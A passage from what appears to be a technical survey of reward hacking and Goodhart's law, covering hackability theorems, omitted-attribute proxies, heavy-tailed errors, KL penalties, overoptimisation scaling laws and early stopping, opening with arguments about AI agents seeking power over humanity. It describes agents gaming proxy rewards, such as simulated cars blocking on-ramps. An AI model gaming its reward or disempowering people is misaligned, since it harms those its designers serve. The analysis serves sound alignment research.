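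In his earlier paper, Thorstad calls a related difficulty the "wise fool problem". The models describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. Defenders can answer from the orthogonality thesis that an agent can understand those reasons and not be moved by them, just as a person can know that a theft is wrong and commit it. Thorstad also separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks for an argument that the motivation will be missing. GPT-4o's refusal is evidence mainly of understanding, because a model's answer about an imagined case may not match what it would do when acting on its own. The theorems provide no evidence that motivation will be missing, because they take the agent's values as given.

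### Power over outcomes and power over people

An agent can gain a great deal of power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend can bring about any pizza with certainty, so each has absolute power over the order, and none has lost power to the others. Thorstad similarly points out that an agent might want to be in the best possible position to help humanity or save the whales.

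The friends can all have absolute power only because they defer to one another. If one insists on mushrooms and another refuses to eat them, neither can guarantee the pizza they want unless the other loses the ability to block it. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous whenever agents want different things and won't defer, but he leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal. Agents who don't disagree about the outcome can still come into the same conflict if they draw on a shared supply of something they need. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent burns the bits in the human region for energy.

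## Testing whether a proxy objective can ever be safe to optimise

The results so far concern what an agent does with the objective it has. That objective may also differ from the one its designer meant, as tray weight differs from coffee. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimises an imperfect proxy and does badly by the true objective as a result. It would help designers to know whether any imperfect proxy is immune to reward hacking.

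### Hackable pairs

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true objective *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and the policies available to the agent.

Suppose a robot can bring its owner nothing, tea or coffee.

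| | Nothing | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The pair is hackable even though both rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order. If the robot chooses at random, with a 40% chance of bringing coffee and a 60% chance of bringing nothing, its expected proxy reward is 1.2 and its expected true reward is 0.8. Always bringing tea earns 1 on both, so switching from tea to the lottery raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

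A learner that keeps raising the proxy reward ends up bringing coffee every time, which is also what the owner wants most, so training won't necessarily produce a robot that plays the lottery. The lottery matters if training stops partway, or if the environment makes getting coffee uncertain. For example, if the coffee machine works only 40% of the time and a failed attempt leaves no time for tea, the robot that maximises the proxy still tries for coffee. The owner would have preferred tea.

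*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), misstates Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability as requiring that optimising the proxy strictly lowers true performance. The definition requires only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they cite experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

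### Why random policies leave so little room

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to every finite MDP in which the agent can use any stochastic policy, which may choose its actions at random. In this setting, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two are *equivalent* (they rank all policies identically) or at least one is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same value). A trivial proxy is safe only because it gives the agent nothing to optimise.

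The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, a version of the visit distribution that counts each action in a state separately. For the robot with the drinks, we can picture every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are nothing, tea and coffee. Lotteries with the same true reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different rewards are parallel. The proxy gives a second set of parallel lines. If the two sets have different slopes, the two lines through any point inside the triangle divide its surroundings into four wedges. Moving from the point into one of these wedges raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. To avoid this, the two sets of lines must have the same slope. The rewards then rise either in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite directions, which makes them hackable.

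In a larger MDP, the lines become flat surfaces in more dimensions. Skalse and colleagues show that if a policy takes every action with some probability, small changes to those probabilities can move the agent's visit counts in every direction the environment allows. So the agent can always reach the bad wedge. Because expected reward is linear in the visit counts, the conclusion extends from that small region to all other policies.

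The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because it needs just one policy together with all its slight variations, and both sets contain such a region. For example, a robot that must bring tea at least 99% of the time can switch from always bringing tea to bringing tea 99% of the time, coffee 0.4% of the time and nothing 0.6% of the time. This raises the proxy reward by 0.002 and lowers the true reward by 0.002, so the pair is still hackable, although the loss is too small for an owner to notice.

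### Finite sets of policies

When the policies considered form a finite set, as the deterministic policies in a finite MDP do, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

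Coarse rewards can fail in the same way. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3, the proxy ranks the first two rooms together above the last one, although the first two are worth only 2.5 in total. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail that stays in. This is hard to check when the designer doesn't know what they have left out.

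These proxies are also safe only if the robot does not randomise. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, but cleaning only the kitchen is truly worth twice as much as cleaning the attic half the time.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Somewhere along the path, two policies must swap rank, and they tie just before they do. The reward function at the first such tie treats as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse any of the true reward's rankings. In the drinks example, lowering the reward for coffee from 2 to 1 gives a proxy of 0, 1 and 1, which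 treats tea and coffee alike but never ranks a worse drink above a better one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot has only three policies, which bring coffee never, half the time or always, and otherwise bring nothing. Their visit counts lie on one line, along which any reward function must rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. A non-trivial proxy therefore either agrees with the true reward on every comparison between policies or gets every comparison backwards.

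### Which reward functions are equivalent

The only useful proxies that pass the strict test are equivalent to the true reward, so it matters how different two equivalent reward functions can look. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when one can turn into the other through some combination of three changes:

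- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* picks a number Φ(*s*) for each state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′.
- *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action while leaving their average the same.

Potential shaping works because the rewards it adds cancel out. If γ is 0.9 and a designer gives the junction in the robot's hallway a potential of 1 and every other state 0, the robot gains 0.9 on entering the junction and loses 1 on leaving it a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Over an endless future, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which is the negative of the starting state's potential. Redistribution works because it leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the kitchen door jams half the time, a reward of 1 for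 getting through and 0 for being stuck is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 either way.

Designers often add reward bonuses to speed up learning. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a way to test whether a bonus could distort the true objective without knowing what that objective is. A bonus preserves the ranking of policies under every reward function exactly when all policies are optimal for the bonus alone. If the bonus alone favours some policies over others, it changes the ranking under at least one reward function.

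Having the same optimal policies is a weaker requirement than having the same ranking of policies. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 share an optimal policy, which is to bring coffee. A designer who is sure the agent will find the optimal policy needs only the weaker requirement, but most training stops short of an optimum.

### How much a bad change can cost

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so a pair of reward functions can be hackable even when the possible damage is tiny. The proxy of 0, 1 and 3 and a proxy of 0, 1 and 2.1 are both hackable. With the first, the most true reward the robot can lose without lowering its proxy reward is 1/3, a sixth of the range from 0 to 2. With the second, it is about 0.05.

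*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between reward functions in a way that tracks how much true reward can be lost by optimising a proxy. Its *STARC metrics* remove any differences due to scaling, shaping and redistribution, then measure the distance that remains. In a given environment, the worst-case loss, as a share of the true reward's range, lies between two fixed multiples of this distance, so the loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Computing the distance requires the true reward. Researchers can therefore use it to test reward-learning methods on problems where they know the true reward, but not to certify a proxy for an objective that nobody has written down.

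An agent with the right objective can still plan with a wrong model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this as a version of the same problem. Two models are *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The older proof of the hackability theorem doesn't apply here, because a policy's value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The paper instead compares gradients, which show how a policy's value under each model changes when the policy changes slightly. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the pair is exploitable. If no such change exists at any policy, the two models rank all policies the same way. The argument also covers reward functions, so it gives a second proof of the hackability theorem. For finite sets of policies, however, an unexploitable alternative model doesn't always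 exist.

The paper then ignores disagreements in which either gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event after a single action. No disagreement exceeds the tolerance as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is at most

½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

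With a tolerance of 1 and a model that is off by at most 1%, the limit is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times more accurate. So the same approximate model can be safe for short plans but unsafe for long ones.

### Comparing the outcome with a starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the strict definition too restrictive because almost no realistic proxy could meet it. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model's behaviour before reward training. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it gets less true reward than the base policy.

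By this definition, the drinks proxy isn't hackable when the robot can bring any drink it chooses. Its optimal policy brings coffee, and no base policy can get more than 2. This fits the intuition that the proxy is decent. But the definition concerns only the end point of optimisation, so it doesn't rule out harm along the way.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the designer wants short commutes and rewards the autonomous cars for average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary driving. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without restraint led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. The environments were mostly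 known cases of reward hacking, so the experiments show that the definition fits such cases but don't show how common they are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this weaker sense, a guarantee that would be nearly impossible under the strict definition.

Between the start and the end point, the true reward depends on how hard the agent optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, when a single setting controls how hard it optimises and some general conditions hold, the true reward has at most one turning point as that setting varies.

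### Leaving out something people value

The hackability theorem assumes almost nothing about how the proxy differs from the true objective, so it can't be used to predict where optimisation will lead. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming a more specific error in the proxy. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, but the proxy includes only some of these attributes.

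Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to divide among revenue, engagement and community well-being, and its true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. An equal split is best, giving a utility of about 5.5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, an agent that optimises the proxy puts 5 units into each, and true utility falls to about 4.5. With natural logarithms in place of square roots, the agent shifts effort in the same direction, but the loss has no limit.

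| Effort on well-being (the rest split equally) | Utility with square roots | Utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 5.48 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 5.24 | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | 4.57 | −1.39 |
| 0.000001 | 4.47 | −10.60 |

The first theorem in the paper explains the direction of the shift. If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and using it to increase one the proxy includes.

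This needn't be a disaster. If the company had started with 9 units on well-being and 0.5 on each of the others, its utility with square roots would have been 4.41, and optimising the proxy would have improved it slightly. The second theorem identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It relies on these assumptions:

1. People value every attribute, and more of it is always better.
2. The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
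3. The attributes compete for limited resources.
4. Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad.
5. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
6. The agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and nobody changes the proxy or stops the agent.

The square-root example fails the fifth assumption, because having no well-being at all contributes 0 and nothing can make it contribute less. With logarithms, each step towards zero costs more than the last. (The theorem lets attributes fall without limit, so strictly it applies once we measure each amount by its logarithm.)

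The fourth assumption fails if people will always accept one unit of revenue in exchange for one unit of well-being. The agent could then keep reducing well-being, even below zero, without lowering total utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their condition is both necessary and sufficient for every proxy of this kind to drive utility arbitrarily low when optimised. It typically holds when each further unit of an attribute is worth less to people or requires giving up more of the others. Both are common in economic life, but whether the loss of something people value can outweigh every gain depends on their values, which the theorem takes as given.

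### What the remedies require

If the agent can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, the designer can fix those attributes at their present levels in the true utility function and use the result as the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. Suppose the company starts with 6 units on revenue, 1 on engagement and 3 on well-being, and utility is the sum of their square roots. An agent that leaves well-being alone moves the other two to 3.5 each, which raises utility from 5.18 to 5.47. But the agent has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed for it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

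Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. In the worst case this does not help, because an agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a minute gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which takes from an omitted attribute only as much as it can use elsewhere. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by how much of the shared resources it takes up. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the proxy also increase people's utility. People have to choose new attributes before the changes become large, so the agent must not alter the world faster than they can respond, and it must let them change its objective.

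Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if utilities are smooth and have diminishing returns. At each stage, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed. In the example, the agent first balances revenue and engagement at 3.5 each. The next proxy pairs well-being, which now has 3 units, with one of the other two, and the amounts move towards 3.33 each. The guarantee assumes that the human can judge at every stage which attributes matter most, but this is much of the information they couldn't write down at the start.

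### Agents that partly share the true objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent gives no weight to anything the proxy omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for an agent that has partly adopted the true objective. It adapts a model from economics in which employees neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. If a quality has a true weight *w* and the evaluation gives it a weight *r*, the agent acts as if the weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. If the evaluation misses the quality, *r* is 0 and the weight falls to (1 − λ)*w*.

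Wang and Huang prove that an agent with a fixed budget then puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation misses, and that the result is worse than the best possible. The theorem doesn't imply that the loss is large. In the company's case, with square roots, all weights equal to 1 and λ at 0.5, the agent still spends 1.1 units on well-being and 4.4 on each of the others. Utility is 5.27, so the loss is about a fifth of the loss when the agent ignored well-being.

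They also propose an index for predicting, before deployment, which qualities an agent will neglect. It divides the weight the agent acts on by the true weight, and they state that an index below 1 means the agent will put too little effort into that quality, even if the evaluation covers it. This can't be right in general, because an index is informative only in comparison with the others. If the evaluation gives revenue and engagement weights of 0.9, each has an index of 0.95, yet the agent spends 4.4 units on each, well above the ideal 3.3, because the index for well-being is only 0.5.

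Their other main result concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of that minimum with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They infer that hacking will become more severe without bound, but this needs a further premise about how much the unchecked qualities matter. Thousands of unchecked interactions could do little harm if people hardly care about most of them, but even one could be ruinous if it determines whether the agent deletes the right file.

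## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect proxy

Almost every useful proxy forms a hackable pair with the true objective, so a designer usually has to work with a flawed proxy and decide how hard to optimise it. A simple model of this decision treats each option's proxy score as its true value plus an error. How hard to optimise then depends largely on the *tails* of the distributions of true value and error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

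### Value plus error

Suppose a designer has a great many candidate answers to a question and keeps those with the highest proxy scores. If value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule. When both means are 0, the expected value is the score multiplied by

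Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

When the true value and the error have equal variances, half of any score is error on average. But a higher score still indicates a higher true value, so stricter selection keeps helping.

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³. The table gives the average true value of the answers the designer keeps.

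| Answers kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, selection helps until the designer is keeping roughly the top tenth of answers. The gain then shrinks to zero, because the top scorers are mostly ordinary answers with large errors. An ordinary answer with an error of about 20 is much more common than an answer with a value of 10. With normal error, by contrast, a score of 20 usually comes from a value of about 10 and an error of about 10, because one normal draw of 20 is far rarer than two draws of 10.

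In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to what it would be without selection as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic", although in this model the designer ends up no worse off than someone who picks at random. They also prove that if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound.

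*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through several pairs of distributions for value and error. When value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection raises true value at first and then has no effect. When the error follows a power law, as in the table, stricter selection raises true value and then lowers it. Among the answers that clear a high threshold, the better ones can even have lower scores on average. Suppose the threshold is 100. With the table's error distribution, errors above *x* average 1.5*x*. An answer worth 0 needs an error above 100 to pass, so its score averages 150. An answer worth 1 needs an error above only 99, so its score averages 1 + 148.5, or 149.5.

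If value also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between score and value among the top scorers approaches 1. Strict selection would then suit a funder who believes a few projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest, provided large assessment errors are much rarer than such projects.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb. If the proxy and the true value have correlation ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These are not general limits. With independent normal errors there is no such limit, and in one of their power-law examples, harm began only at a share of about one in four million, although the rule gives one in 256.

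### When the error depends on the value

These results all assume that a proxy is equally likely to overrate good and bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If value and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold is about (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times the threshold. They assume that *a* is greater than *b*, which keeps this fraction positive. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 for independent errors, 0.62 for a covariance of 0.3 and 0.78 for a covariance of −0.3. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and value among the selected options still falls towards zero, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because true value keeps rising.

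Other kinds of dependence can spoil selection even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of value, but makes errors only about mediocre options, those worth between −1 and 1. An option worth 10 gets exactly the right score, but such options are so rare that nearly every score of 10 belongs to a mediocre option with a large error. They state that the average value of the top scorers tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the least error to reach the threshold. In either case, the average value stops growing.

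In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true value has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. Stricter selection then pushes the average true value down towards 0. At a threshold of 10, the average is roughly 0.01 for one heavy-tailed error distribution and 0.001 for another with a lighter tail. The lighter tail gives the worse result here, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. In a more extreme case from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but a heavier tail for worse options. The average true value then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

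El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The designer's measure of user satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. They say this simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about practice, but it shows how a modest mistake in the designer's model can lead to large errors when an algorithm changes its own environment.

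### Why a KL penalty may not help

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they usually penalise the language model for moving away from its base policy. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*,

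Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)),

where P(*x*) and Q(*x*) are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to answer *x*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the base policy has a probability of 10⁻¹² of producing answers with a proxy reward of one million. A new policy produces them 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. These answers are now a billion times more likely, and the natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7. The divergence weights this logarithm by how often the new policy produces the answers, so it is only about 0.02 nats, while the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000. If the answers are useless but not harmful, true value hardly changes.

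The same gain requires even less KL divergence further out in a heavy tail. If answers with a reward of 100 million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ under the base policy, a new policy needs to produce them only 0.001% of the time to raise the average reward by 1,000, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.00024 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the proxy reward is instead normally distributed, a policy within 0.02 nats of the base policy can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

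This theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. With a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which could still raise true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average proxy reward is very large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the fixed divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

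"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on the random strings and for Starling on the written texts. Starling's results on the random strings were ambiguous.

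Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would rate very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that the low-divergence exploit in the worked example wasn't available in Starling, though the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed rewards also don't guarantee light-tailed errors, since heavy tails in value and error could in principle cancel out.

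A designer can rule out this kind of exploit by capping the reward. That works well if extreme rewards are mistakes, but not if true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its reward is capped, it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can establish in advance that the tails of the error distribution are safe. Developers can't write down the true objective, so they can't calculate that distribution. Even a perfectly specified objective wouldn't remove the problem, because a trained model would still differ from the best possible one. Its architecture can't represent every function, its data are finite, and its training stops short of the optimum. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can locate the point at which optimisation turns harmful,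 and call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

The argument supports caution about extrapolating, since tests at moderate levels of optimisation provide little evidence about the far tail. There is weaker support for its claim that harmful optimisation is a plausible default. The theorems it relies on cover particular families of distributions, and the tests by Kwa and colleagues point towards light tails in at least two reward models. The proposal is also subject to the problem it describes, because nobody can tell whether a given limit falls before the breaking point if that point cannot be located.

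### Curves from experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to provide the "gold" reward. They used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

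They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n,
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

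Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the formula implies that the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

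Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true value, since under them true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that if reward models have light tails, the fall probably comes from a dependence between error and value.

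In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point but didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit another.

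The formula predicts that collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the proxy *k* times over the same total distance *d* adds β*d* log *k* to the final reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from ten to twenty.

Later work found similar curves in other settings, and Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but so did a quadratic in *d*, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

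The most recent measurements concern how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A developer has *M* comparisons between answers, and any one answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. They prove that no policy within a KL budget of *K* nats can gain more than

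σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

The budget limits how far the policy can favour good answers over the base policy's usual ones. The data also limit the gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and the developer has learned nothing about the rest. A budget of roughly log(*pM*) nats is therefore about right. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one adds risk without raising the possible gain. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 1%, the data term is 8.7 nats and the ceiling on the gain is 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises that ceiling only to 4.7.

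To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80% for the square root of *M* and 57% for *M*. The square root of log *M* fitted clearly better than log *M* only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

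The formula puts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict a decline in true reward. Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is nearly attainable using a proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy eventually stops helping but never hurts. Trained reward models don't have this property, so a developer who sets the budget from the formula still needs to check for a decline. The developer also needs a value for *p*, which Aouad and colleagues treat only as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

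### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for why the true reward rises and then falls, and a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the robot's true rewards for bringing nothing, tea or coffee are now 0, 2 and 1, and its proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training shifts its probabilities in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest.

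| Point in training | Nothing | Tea | Coffee | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Robot stops bringing nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the robot takes probability away from "nothing", which is bad under both rewards. Once that probability reaches zero, the robot can raise the proxy reward only by replacing tea with coffee, which lowers the true reward. In a larger MDP, the same thing happens in the space of visit counts, where training reaches the boundary of what the environment allows and has to turn and follow it.

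Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two reward functions as an angle, which is one of the STARC metrics. In the example, the angle is about 49 degrees. Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on this angle. The rule stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in visit counts falls below sin θ times what it would be if the policy could move freely in the proxy's direction. Below that rate, the next step would lower the policy's score on some reward function within θ of the proxy.

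In the example, the proxy rises on the second leg at about 0.33 times its initial rate. A designer who uses the angle of 49 degrees sets the limit at its sine, about 0.76, and so stops at the turn, with a true reward of 1.4. A designer who wrongly believes that the angle is at most 15 degrees sets the limit at 0.26 and continues until the true reward has fallen back to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule is designed to prevent a fall under every true objective within the angle, including many under which further training would have increased the reward. The loss tended to be smaller when the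 proxy was close to the true reward.

The guarantee holds only if the limit on the angle is correct. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating that limit from a sample of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements. For a system as large as a language model, visit counts are also hard to compute, and estimates of them may be noisy.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

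true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

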